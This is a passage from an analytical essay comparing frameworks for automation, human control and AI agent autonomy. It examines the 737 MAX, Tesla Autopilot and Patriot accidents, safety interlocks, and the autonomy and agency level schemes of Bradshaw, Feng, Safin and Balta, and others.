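The objection also applies less to the many systems at the upper right that don't need anyone to monitor them. A photographer looks at the screen only long enough to get the picture, and a patient squeezes the trigger of a pain pump when it hurts. Neither has to watch for hours for a rare fault. The objection is strongest for cars, aircraft and industrial plants, where the machine acts continuously and a mistake can become dangerous before anyone notices.

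### Better displays and control centres

Shneiderman concedes both problems and wants to improve the conditions under which people supervise. He says interfaces should continuously show what the machine is doing, confirm each command and let people reverse their actions. He also wants control centres for some systems, like the one in his pain pump example.

Control centres can help a user who is in pain, asleep or untrained. But they move the monitoring to other people, who also get bored. The industrial operators that Bainbridge described already worked in control rooms. A centre is more promising if its staff respond to alarms and requests for help than if they watch hundreds of machines that are nearly always working.

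Aviation offers some support for better displays. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main task for human factors specialists is to specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed but still leads to a dangerous event. The paper gives examples in which flight crews did not get this information. In these cases the crews had poor control because of the interface, and a better one might have given them more control with the same level of automation.

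The most direct test of this answer gave a mixed result. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. In two of them, the displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices that each managed a small part of the plant, and the crews appeared to benefit. In the third, software took control of the plant and carried out the procedures, while separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers did not find the same benefits in that experiment.

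Good displays may therefore help least in systems that take over long sequences of decisions and actions, which is where Shneiderman's argument most depends on them. One experiment can't establish this, since other displays might have worked better. But Sadeghian and Hassenzahl offer a possible reason. They think a machine can explain some of its actions afterwards, but that explaining everything as it happens would probably overload people with information.

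They also describe an inherent conflict between giving people control and having automation that largely controls itself. The conflict is real when someone has to understand the process well enough to take it over at short notice, but it doesn't hold in general. A phone camera largely controls its own exposure, and its user can still decide what the picture looks like.

### Which kind of independence survives

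The two axes remain conceptually independent despite all of these objections. The experiments even depend on this, because researchers could not ask whether automation weakens people's ability to take over if the two were the same thing by definition. But conceptual independence alone can't refute the single scale, because two different things can still always move in opposite directions. A pair of systems that doesn't follow this pattern, such as the two cameras, refutes the scale as a general law, and such pairs also justify drawing two axes.

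The two axes are only partly independent. Designers can combine high automation with high human control for many tasks, but some tasks happen too fast for a person to control, and others no longer serve their purpose if a machine does them. Outside education software, there is little systematic data on how often each combination occurs.

The two axes are not causally independent, because automating a task can raise or lower people's control over it. Surgical robots and anti-lock brakes increase their users' control, while the software in the air traffic experiment left students slower to step in. The effect depends on the task, the kind of control and what people do with the attention they save. Someone who automates one more step of a task therefore can't assume that the system will move straight to the right on the grid, with human control unchanged. If people keep the same authority but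 get less practice and follow the process less closely, their control will stay the same in normal use but drop when the automation fails.

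## Excessive automation and excessive human control

Shneiderman names three disasters as cases of too much automation: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the death of a Tesla driver in 2016, and the shooting down of two friendly aircraft by Patriot missiles in 2003. Official reports on all three describe failures that people could not correct in time, but the amount of automation explains less about these failures than Shneiderman's description suggests.

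### How one faulty sensor brought down a 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

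MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle between wing and air, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. It worked as follows:

1. The sensor gives a reading above a set threshold.
2. MCAS tilts the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, which pushes the nose down.
3. The pilot pulls back on the control column, or uses a switch on it to tilt the stabilizer back electrically.
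4. Using the switch resets MCAS. If the reading is still high five seconds later, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

When the sensor works, the cycle ends as the nose comes down. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high throughout, so the cycle continued. MCAS first activated about two minutes after takeoff, when the pilots retracted the flaps, and then more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The captain reversed most of these nose-down movements and held his altitude. He then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer used the switch too briefly each time, and soon even a pull of 103 pounds on the column could not hold the nose up. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

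The pilots knew nothing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. Because of a software error, the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft. The pilots felt the control column shake violently, which warns of a stall, and saw messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer spent much of the flight looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

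They still had ways to save the aircraft. They could have held the electric switch long enough to undo each movement fully, or stopped using it so that MCAS didn't reset. They could also have flipped two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, then adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel. Pilots of the earlier 737 had memorized the cutout procedure, but training for the MAX did not repeat it, and this crew got no alert that it applied. Shneiderman's claim that Boeing had not trained pilots to switch to manual override is therefore slightly too simple.

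On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them by warning that the aircraft was diving, but they still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Boeing had followed guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, in assuming that pilots would respond within 3 seconds. Both crews did pull on the column about that fast, but they did not yet know why it was heavy.

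Concealment doesn't fully explain the second crash. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to use the cutout switches after a false sensor reading. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted the wrong way, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric system appears to have been on again. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

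### Whether MCAS was too much automation

MCAS did a very small share of the flying, and only when the autopilot was off. If the task is flying the aircraft, a 737 MAX was less automated with MCAS active than on autopilot. The crash looks like excessive automation only if we define the task as adjusting the stabilizer. MCAS could start doing that by itself, repeat it indefinitely and eventually overpower the control column.

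The human control axis explains the MCAS failure better than the automation axis does. The pilots could stop MCAS and undo what it did, but they lacked the understanding to do either in time. A rater who assumed a broken sensor and scored the pilots' ability to stop, undo and understand MCAS's actions separately would have seen the problem.

Neither axis shows that MCAS relied on a single sensor. A version that compared both sensors would sit at the same point on the grid in normal flight, and it could have detected the disagreement on Flight 610. KNKT found that Boeing could have used both sensors, but that Boeing's own safety rating didn't require it. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would correct it. The rating also excused Boeing from a detailed analysis of what could make MCAS fail, so the assumption about human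 control weakened the design of the machine.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and that removing any of them would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Boeing has since redesigned how the sensors work with MCAS.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of a truck that was turning left across its path. The Tesla's driver died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

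NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructed the trip from the car's records. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven warnings to hold the wheel. He could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond, but he neither braked nor steered.

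The driver had full authority over the car, and 10 seconds is ample time for an attentive person to brake. In principle the car belonged at the upper right of the grid, but he wasn't watching the road. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

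This is an awkward example of excessive automation, because more automation might also have helped. Neither Autopilot nor the emergency brake was designed to recognise a vehicle crossing the road ahead. A brake that recognised one might have saved the driver without taking any control from him. The danger came from letting drivers rely on the car in situations it couldn't handle. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic, but the software let the driver turn it on elsewhere.

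A misleading product name may have widened that gap, as Shneiderman suggests. Christopher Hart, an NTSB member, made the same point in a concurring statement that the chairman joined, arguing that the public may take "Autopilot" to mean that they needn't pay attention. This is plausible, but the Board's own findings don't mention the name, and nothing in the report shows that it misled this driver. Shneiderman also quotes a line criticising automation introduced "because we can", which he attributes to the NTSB's report, but it comes from Hart's statement.

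After the crash, Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel before getting a warning, and made the software disable automatic steering after three warnings. The NTSB doubted that touching the wheel was a good measure of attention, since a driver can do it without looking at the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records that another Tesla driver died in Florida in March 2019 when the car hit a truck's trailer at an intersection.

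### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body, identified three shortfalls.

The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. Batteries also got little information from other parts of the air defence network, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

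Those numbers matter more than the amount of automation. Suppose the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a mass attack by hundreds of missiles, with few friendly aircraft in the air, the error would hardly ever occur. Across 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles. The Board similarly noted that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could kill someone.

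People also took part in at least one of the decisions. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command said that the crew who shot down the Tornado "fired in perceived self-defense" and followed existing rules. Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew had causal power but very poor epistemic access. Adding a second button to confirm the launch would not have given them a better reason to hold fire.

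The Board recommended more operator control together with new software, displays and training. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) argues that automation gives operators more to learn, because they take on new work in monitoring the machine and coordinating with it. Training is easy to neglect because people expect automation to leave operators with less to learn.

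The Patriot is a difficult case for Shneiderman's grid. He lists defensive weapons among the devices that properly combine high automation with low human control, yet he also cites the Patriot as a disaster of excessive autonomy. Both descriptions are partly true. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But the same levels of automation and human control could make a battery a good design against missiles and a dangerous one when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

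### Three interlocks against human error

Excessive human control can let people make deadly mistakes, and Shneiderman gives several examples of interlocks that prevent them. Positive train control limits a train's speed on curves and near terminals, whatever the engineer does. An alcohol ignition lock keeps a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. Jet aircraft slow down after landing with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forward. An interlock blocks the reversers until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the wheels are on the ground.

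On 12 May 2015, an Amtrak train in Philadelphia entered a curve with a 50 mph limit at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. Positive train control would have slowed the train, but it was not yet operating on that stretch. The system would have prevented the engineer from taking the curve at twice the limit, but he would have lost no control he needed, because no one ever has a good reason to do that.

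Alcohol locks work well while they are in place. Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2011 and found that drivers with a lock were re-arrested for drunk driving less often than comparable drivers without one, with a median reduction of 67%. After the locks came off, the difference largely disappeared. The lock prevents drunk driving but doesn't change the driver's habits, which is a reason to keep it fitted for longer.

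The thrust-reverser interlock can be dangerous when it relies on the wrong condition. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in gusty wind, with one side touching down first. The main wheels on the other side took about nine seconds to settle, and until then the aircraft's logic blocked the reversers, which the pilots had been right to call for. The aircraft, which had also landed fast and far down the runway, ran off the end, and two people died.

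A guard against excessive human control can itself become excessive automation. Similarly, Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft behave predictably near a stall, and it did harm by acting on a false reading. An interlock is still usually safer because it only blocks an action, whereas MCAS acted repeatedly.

Human control becomes excessive when one plausible mistake can cause irreversible harm. The grid's vertical axis doesn't measure that harm, so a system's height on the grid doesn't explain these dangers either. A pianist, for example, has even more complete control than a train engineer, but a wrong note hurts nobody.

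### Whether "excessive" is only hindsight

A sceptic could say that calling automation or human control "excessive" means only that it led to an accident. Shneiderman sets no threshold for either danger region. Before the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, MCAS looked like a minor aid that a regulator had approved, and few people would have placed it in the region of excessive automation.

Part of the answer is that people knew about the weaknesses in advance.

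| Case | Known before the accident | A test that could have exposed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | False stall warnings, mostly from faulty angle sensors, had occurred 25 times on 737s in 17 years | Give pilots a false sensor reading in a simulator, with every alarm it causes and repeated MCAS activations |
| Tesla Autopilot | Carmakers had not designed emergency brakes to respond to crossing vehicles | Record where owners use the system and how closely they watch the road |
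| Patriot | Friend-or-foe identification had done badly in exercises | Run the automatic procedure against traffic that is almost all friendly |

*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the Army's briefing on the shootings acknowledged the results of earlier exercises and advised crews to operate the Patriot manually. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would undo each movement. In the simulator, Boeing tested an unwanted stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at low speed. Boeing also left out the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off.

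But this answer may also rely on hindsight. Most products have known weaknesses and never cause a disaster, and investigators look for missed warnings only after something has gone wrong. Those 25 false stall warnings occurred over more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in every 10 million hours. It would be impractical for aircraft designers to treat every fault that rare as a sign of excessive automation.

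A useful test must therefore be one that acceptable designs can pass. One such test compares how long people have before a serious fault causes irreversible harm with how long typical users take to notice, understand and correct the fault. If users usually need more time than they have, human control can't be the safeguard, whatever switches the design provides. The machine must then be reliable enough to act alone, or too weak to do serious harm. An airbag passes because manufacturers test it on the assumption that no one will step in. MCAS fails the test because its safety case depended on a quick human correction that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

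The NTSB recommended much the same for aircraft. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alarm a fault can trigger when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking such assumptions. The NTSB's chairman said in an announcement that the pilots had not responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

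The test needs enough people who resemble the real users and don't know what is coming. Two Lion Air crews met the same fault and one landed safely, so MCAS could have passed a trial with a single crew. The conditions must also match real use. Autopilot should be tested with owners who are bored after months of driving, and the Patriot with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

A designer can check for excessive human control by asking whether one likely mistake would do irreversible harm before anyone could correct it, and whether the action ever has a legitimate use. The designer can block an action that never has one, such as taking a curve at twice the speed limit. If the action is sometimes legitimate, as when a parent speeds to hospital, the block needs an exception or an override, which people may also misuse.

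These tests let a designer detect excessive automation or excessive human control before an accident, but applying them still takes judgment. Someone must decide how many crews out of a hundred may fail to recover before the design is unacceptable, and that number depends on how many people would die if a crew failed.

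## Other pairs of axes for describing autonomy

Neither axis of Shneiderman's grid measures how well a machine does its job, so a safer version of MCAS could have occupied the same point as the one Boeing built. Other researchers have proposed pairs of axes that include a machine's competence, or what it can reach and change. Several call one axis "autonomy", though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

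### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

"Autonomy" has two everyday senses, and Bradshaw and colleagues made each one an axis. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help. French speakers, for example, call someone who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, like that of an autonomous region within a country. Such a region can still depend on money from the capital, so self-directedness doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a task competently by itself, and self-directed if people let it act without restraint.

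A figure in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) plots self-sufficiency against self-directedness and names a problem in each corner.

| Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Burden | The machine needs so much help that it saves people little work |
| High | Low | Under-reliance | People hold back a machine that could do the job |
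| Low | High | Over-trust | People let a machine act freely in situations it can't handle |
| High | High | Not well understood | The machine is capable and free to act, but people can't follow what it is doing |

Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to increase a machine's freedom and competence together, giving it more freedom only as it becomes more competent. This moves the machine diagonally from the burden corner, where both are low, to the corner where both are high. Even there, people have to understand the machine to work with it.

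This model describes some of the accidents in the previous section better than the grid does. The 2016 Tesla crash was a case of over-trust. So were the Patriot shootdowns, because the batteries were just as self-directed among friendly aircraft as against missiles, but less self-sufficient.

### Holding a capable machine back

Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a failure would have been very costly.

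NASA's caution may have been sensible, although Bradshaw and colleagues treat under-reliance as an error, the opposite of over-trust. Nobody can free a rover stuck on Mars, whereas driving it too carefully mostly loses time. The engineers also had to judge the rovers' competence from limited experience, and a machine can be competent before anyone has good evidence that it is. Holding it back is clearly a mistake only when that evidence exists and the caution does more harm than the failures it prevents would have done.

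*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that treats this kind of restraint as normal. It uses almost the same two axes as Bradshaw and colleagues. One is what an AI system can do (C1 to C5), and the other is how much autonomy the company allows it (A1 to A5). At A1 the system acts only when a person calls on it, at A2 it gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and at A5 it runs by itself under policies that people approved beforehand.

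ExxonMobil has deployed two systems with less autonomy than they are capable of, the kind of gap that Zheng and colleagues call "a deliberate governance choice". One system finds gaps in sensor data from drilling, works out what caused them and runs jobs to fill them. It can plan and carry out the whole sequence (C4), but the company allows it only A3 because a badly chosen job can corrupt downstream data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in a well.

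In this scheme, a system's autonomy level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C3 system can operate at A3 but not at A4. This rules out 10 of the 25 possible combinations, all of them cases of over-trust.

The ceiling fits simple machines poorly. A thermostat does no planning, so it would rank at C1 at best and be limited to acting on command, yet people safely leave thermostats running all winter. The scheme is meant for AI systems, but a simple AI agent that does one easy job reliably would face the same limit. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. Self-sufficiency avoids the problem because it describes competence at a particular task, not general ability.

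### How far the two models disagree

Self-directedness is roughly the reverse of human control, and self-sufficiency is close to computer automation. On Shneiderman's grid, Bradshaw and colleagues' diagonal would run from the upper left (high control, low automation) to the lower right (low control, high automation). This is the same line as the old single scale, which is surprising because they argue against levels of automation. Shneiderman wants designers to increase automation while keeping control high, which would put their designs in the corner that Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance.

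The Mars rovers seem to confirm that the two sides want opposite things. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2022 book, Shneiderman praises the rovers for combining high human control with high automation. He says they sense obstacles and plan ways around them, while dozens of operators in NASA's control centres run their systems. The other side considers this combination a waste of the machine's abilities.

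But the two pairs of axes don't match exactly. Computer automation is the work a machine does, while self-sufficiency is the work it could do well. A rover that can navigate but isn't allowed to would be high on self-sufficiency and low on automation, so Shneiderman's goal would be to let it do more. Shneiderman may also have different rovers in mind from Bradshaw and colleagues, who refer only to early ones.

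A person can control a machine's goal while the machine directs the process, so human control and self-directedness aren't exact opposites either. Shneiderman uses a well-designed thermostat as an example of high control with high automation, while Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with "an admirable degree of self-sufficiency and self-directedness" at its limited task. Both descriptions are right, because the resident chooses the temperature and the thermostat turns the heating on and off to maintain it.

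Bradshaw and colleagues also ask for some of the control that Shneiderman wants to keep. They complain about machines that can't show what they are doing or when they will finish, and they think it is even worse when a machine can't respond to human direction when something goes wrong. For many systems, the two sides would probably accept the same design, in which people no longer have to approve every step but still set the machine's goals, can see what it is doing and can stop it.

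They still differ over what needs justifying. Bradshaw and colleagues see restraining a competent machine as a drawback, so someone should have a reason for doing it. Shneiderman usually starts with human control, and designers need a reason to give it up, such as a lack of time or a long record of success. If a rover had crossed flat ground by itself for a year without trouble, its engineers should stop checking every route under Bradshaw and colleagues' model. Shneiderman's model might lead to the same decision, but more slowly.

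### Whether machines are teammates

The two sides disagree more openly about whether people should think of machines as teammates. Johnson et al. noted in *Coactive Design* that American plans for civilian and military robots widely treated them as teammates. In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman mentions their work and denies that computers are "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners".

Bradshaw and colleagues use "team player" to mean anyone or anything that can observe, understand and predict what the others on the team are doing. They want machines that can work with people on the same task at the same time, as well as do tasks for them. In computer security, for example, human analysts and software agents can work so closely together to interpret an unfolding attack that it makes little sense to ask when one hands over to the other.

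Shneiderman objects that people, unlike computers, are legally and morally responsible for what they do. He also thinks designers who imitate human teammates fail to use what computers do best. In his example, a team designed a rescue robot to send its operators text descriptions of its video images, when they would have learned more, and faster, from the video itself. He prefers the word "tele-bot", for a device that a person controls remotely, and quotes a warning by the researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass that "robots fail as teammates" and disappoint people who expect a human partner.

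Bradshaw and colleagues agree with Shneiderman that only people are held responsible for consequences and that only people decide what authority to delegate. They stress how differently people and machines understand the world, so by "team player" they don't mean an artificial colleague of equal standing. The rescue robot is a good argument against imitating people, but a robot could send video and still work closely with its operators. Shneiderman himself accepts limited, proven features of teammate designs and doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates.

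Both sides cite the same 2004 paper, in which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges in making automation a team player. Bradshaw and colleagues draw requirements from it, while Shneiderman takes it as a warning, though he says Klein and colleagues intended it as both.

One of the ten challenges, that a machine should be able to negotiate with people about goals, does make a practical difference. A teammate can object to an instruction, whereas a tele-bot is supposed to carry it out. Waymo's taxis behave more like teammates here, because a car can reject the path that a remote assistant proposes. Rejecting it is useful when the car has detected a cyclist whom the assistant can't see, but harmful when only the assistant has understood that the road is closed. Neither side offers an experiment that compares the two designs in the same machine, so the choice probably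 has to depend on whether the machine or the person is likely to have better information.

### Autonomy and agency in AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an AI agent's autonomy from its agency. Autonomy is how far its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. Agency is its capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on its tools. The paper separates the two because developers can change what an agent is able to do by giving it different tools.

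An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day unsupervised in the background, has low agency and high autonomy. One that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. A developer worried about an agent can therefore take away a tool or make the agent ask before using it.

This definition of agency still combines the capacity to act purposefully with what an agent can reach with its tools and permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls only the first "agency" and calls the second "action space". Taking away an agent's web access shrinks its action space but leaves its ability to plan unchanged.

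Feng and colleagues divide autonomy, but not agency, into five levels named after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine that at each one a user asks the same agent, with the same tools, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plan the work and decide on each action |
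| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and divides the tasks with the user | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks for the user's views | Pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone unless something blocks it or needs approval | Supply a missing password, and approve or reject certain actions |
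| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read the activity logs and switch the agent off |

The agent itself is the same in every row, so its autonomy is the developer's choice, and a very capable agent can still be at L1. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to help decide how strictly an organisation should govern its agents.

The levels can't replace the human control axis, though, because the user may be another AI system. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a person's medical question to a specialist agent, which makes the chatbot the specialist's user. If the specialist consulted the chatbot at every step, its level of autonomy would be low, even though no human was involved in its work.

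The levels also combine how much an agent asks of its user with how much the user is able to do. A coding agent on full automatic approval, like those in Anthropic's usage study, asks for very little, which suggests L5, but its user can interrupt it and change its work, which suggests L2. No level describes an agent that rarely needs its user but lets the user step in at any time, the combination Shneiderman recommends. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, similarly warns against equating autonomy with the absence of human control.

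To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of tasks without any help, then adding more user involvement each round until its success rate passes a threshold. An agent that passes without help is at L5. But this test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to a choice by its developer. An agent could fail the first round because it lacks the skill or because its developer made it wait for approval, and we couldn't tell which from its level.

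### Safin and Balta's design space

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds five levels of agency to Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Safin and Balta, of the Bavarian state research institute fortiss, designed their scheme for public offices and other regulated organisations.

| Agency level | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Only the material a person gives it | Summarises a document |
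| L2 | Safe tools with no outside connection | Flags missing fields in a draft form |
| L3 | Outside sources, which it can only read | Searches a database of court cases |
| L4 | Outside records, with changes that are easy to undo | Creates a pending note for a caseworker to review |
| L5 | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo | Submits a final filing |

The top two levels differ only in how hard it is to reverse an action. Safin and Balta treat this difficulty as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. An official's signature on a payment may make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover.

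They describe four example configurations:

- **A, the baseline (low agency, low autonomy):** A person pastes in a text, and the agent summarises it. The person then copies the summary into another system by hand.
- **B, the supertool (high agency, low autonomy):** The agent can update official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers each step.
- **C, the autonomous monitor (read-only agency, high autonomy):** The agent scans new legislation continuously and posts briefings for staff, but can't change any official record.
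- **D, the transformative agent (high agency, high autonomy):** The agent handles a whole procurement process and writes to official records at each step. A person watches and may intervene, but doesn't approve individual actions.

Safin and Balta consider B and C workable even under strict rules. A is hardly worth deploying because it saves so little effort, and D, which would save the most, is the hardest to deploy. They sketch curves that join configurations of equal "operational viability", meaning that a designer under a given set of rules would have no reason to prefer one to another. Along such a curve, a designer trades some agency for more autonomy, or the reverse.

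They treat the axes as coupled because of this trade-off. A person who checks each step can correct an agent's mistakes before they do damage. More autonomy means fewer checks, so the agent should have only the powers it can use reliably by itself. EU rules on human oversight and data protection add to the pressure to limit those powers.

In the experiments on automation failure, more automation made people worse at taking over. Autonomy and agency are linked differently. Raising an agent's autonomy changes how much agency it is prudent to give the agent, but not how much it has, because an agent doesn't lose access to a database when people stop watching it. Safin and Balta therefore disagree with Feng and colleagues less than they suggest. Feng and colleagues call the two concepts distinct but closely related. They also propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy and that a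 developer would have to renew after giving the agent a new tool.

Safin and Balta acknowledge that the curves are only a sketch. Viability is hard to interpret because it combines usefulness with risk. A has low viability because the agent does too little, while D has low viability because the agent could do too much harm. The trade-off also depends on the AI model's quality. A task that needs human approval with a weak model may be safe without approval if a stronger model makes few enough errors.

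One of Safin and Balta's own examples comes close to D. A public organisation uses an agent to classify incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department, which they rate as L4 agency. When the agent's confidence in its classification is high, it sends the email without approval, at L5 autonomy. Otherwise, an expert reviews the item first. High agency and high autonomy are acceptable together here because the recipients can correct a mistake. An email sent to the wrong customer could be much harder to put right, so the same tool can have a different agency level depending on who receives the message.

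Safin and Balta also let the observer intervene at L5, whereas Feng and colleagues only let the observer switch the agent off. Two products labeled L5 could therefore give people very different amounts of control.

### Three machines in three models

The table below includes the ratings that Shneiderman, and Bradshaw and colleagues, gave the thermostat and the rovers. The other placements are illustrative and follow from the definitions. The last column uses Safin and Balta's levels.

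| Machine | Human control and computer automation | Self-sufficiency and self-directedness | Agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home thermostat | High control, high automation | High on both, for this one task | L4 agency, L5 autonomy |
| Mars rover under detailed direction | High control; high automation only if it navigates for itself | High self-sufficiency, low self-directedness | L5 agency, L1 autonomy |
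| Coding agent that asks before consequential actions | High control, high automation | Self-sufficiency depends on the task; limited self-directedness | L4 or L5 agency, L4 autonomy |
| The same agent on automatic approval | Somewhat less control, high automation | Same self-sufficiency; high self-directedness | Same agency, L5 autonomy |

A weakness of the agency levels is that they are based on the type of access and how reversible the changes are, but not on how many things an agent can affect. The thermostat gets L4 because it can make a change that is easy to undo, which puts it at the same level as an agent with permission to edit every case file in a government office. Feng and colleagues would presumably rate the thermostat's agency as low, since its only tool is a switch for the heating.

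The agency axis draws attention to a risk that the other models leave out, that a wrong move by the rover could end the mission. Only self-sufficiency, of the six axes, shows ability that NASA isn't using. None of the models shows the communication delay. At a distance of 100 million miles, a radio signal takes about nine minutes to arrive, so an operator sees the rover approaching a hazard nine minutes late, and the command to stop takes another nine minutes to reach it. The operators have a great deal of control over the rover's plans but almost none over what it does in the next few minutes. Neither a single rating of "high" nor the label "operator" shows this difference.

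Turning on automatic approval moves the coding agent very little on the grid, because the user loses only the chance to veto actions in advance, but it moves the agent a long way in the other two models. Whether the change is dangerous depends partly on agency. Zheng and colleagues count saving code to a shared repository as reversible, because the repository keeps the old version. An agent that can also delete customers' data is at L5, where giving up approvals matters much more. The danger also depends on self-sufficiency, because the same setting could be reasonable for a routine repair but over-trust for a redesign of unfamiliar software. Only the grid would distinguish this agent from one that nobody could interrupt, provided the rater assesses the power to stop the agent separately.

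### Newer schemes from late 2026

Each of these models rates one machine at a time, but a programmer may now have many agents working at once. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), covers this with a separate axis called "orchestration", which runs from one agent to a system that assigns a continuous stream of work to many. Its other axis, "agency", is how far a single agent goes without its user, which Feng and colleagues would call autonomy.

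Orchestration affects human control in a way that no rating of an individual agent would show. Someone who moves from one coding agent to twenty has the same controls for each, but can give each only about a twentieth of the attention. Osmani expects such people to step in only when something fails, so they depend on automated tests and other evidence to detect failures. Osmani still arranges the stages of adoption on a single ladder of six levels, arguing that orchestration matters only near the top.

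Other recent work moves further back toward a single dimension. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies AI agents on six axes, but one of them, "level of autonomy and human control", treats more autonomy as less human control. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers will accept from AI, deliberately uses a single scale so that very different tasks can be compared, which is a good reason in a survey. The study found that the level developers accept differs by type of task, and a single scale was enough to show this.

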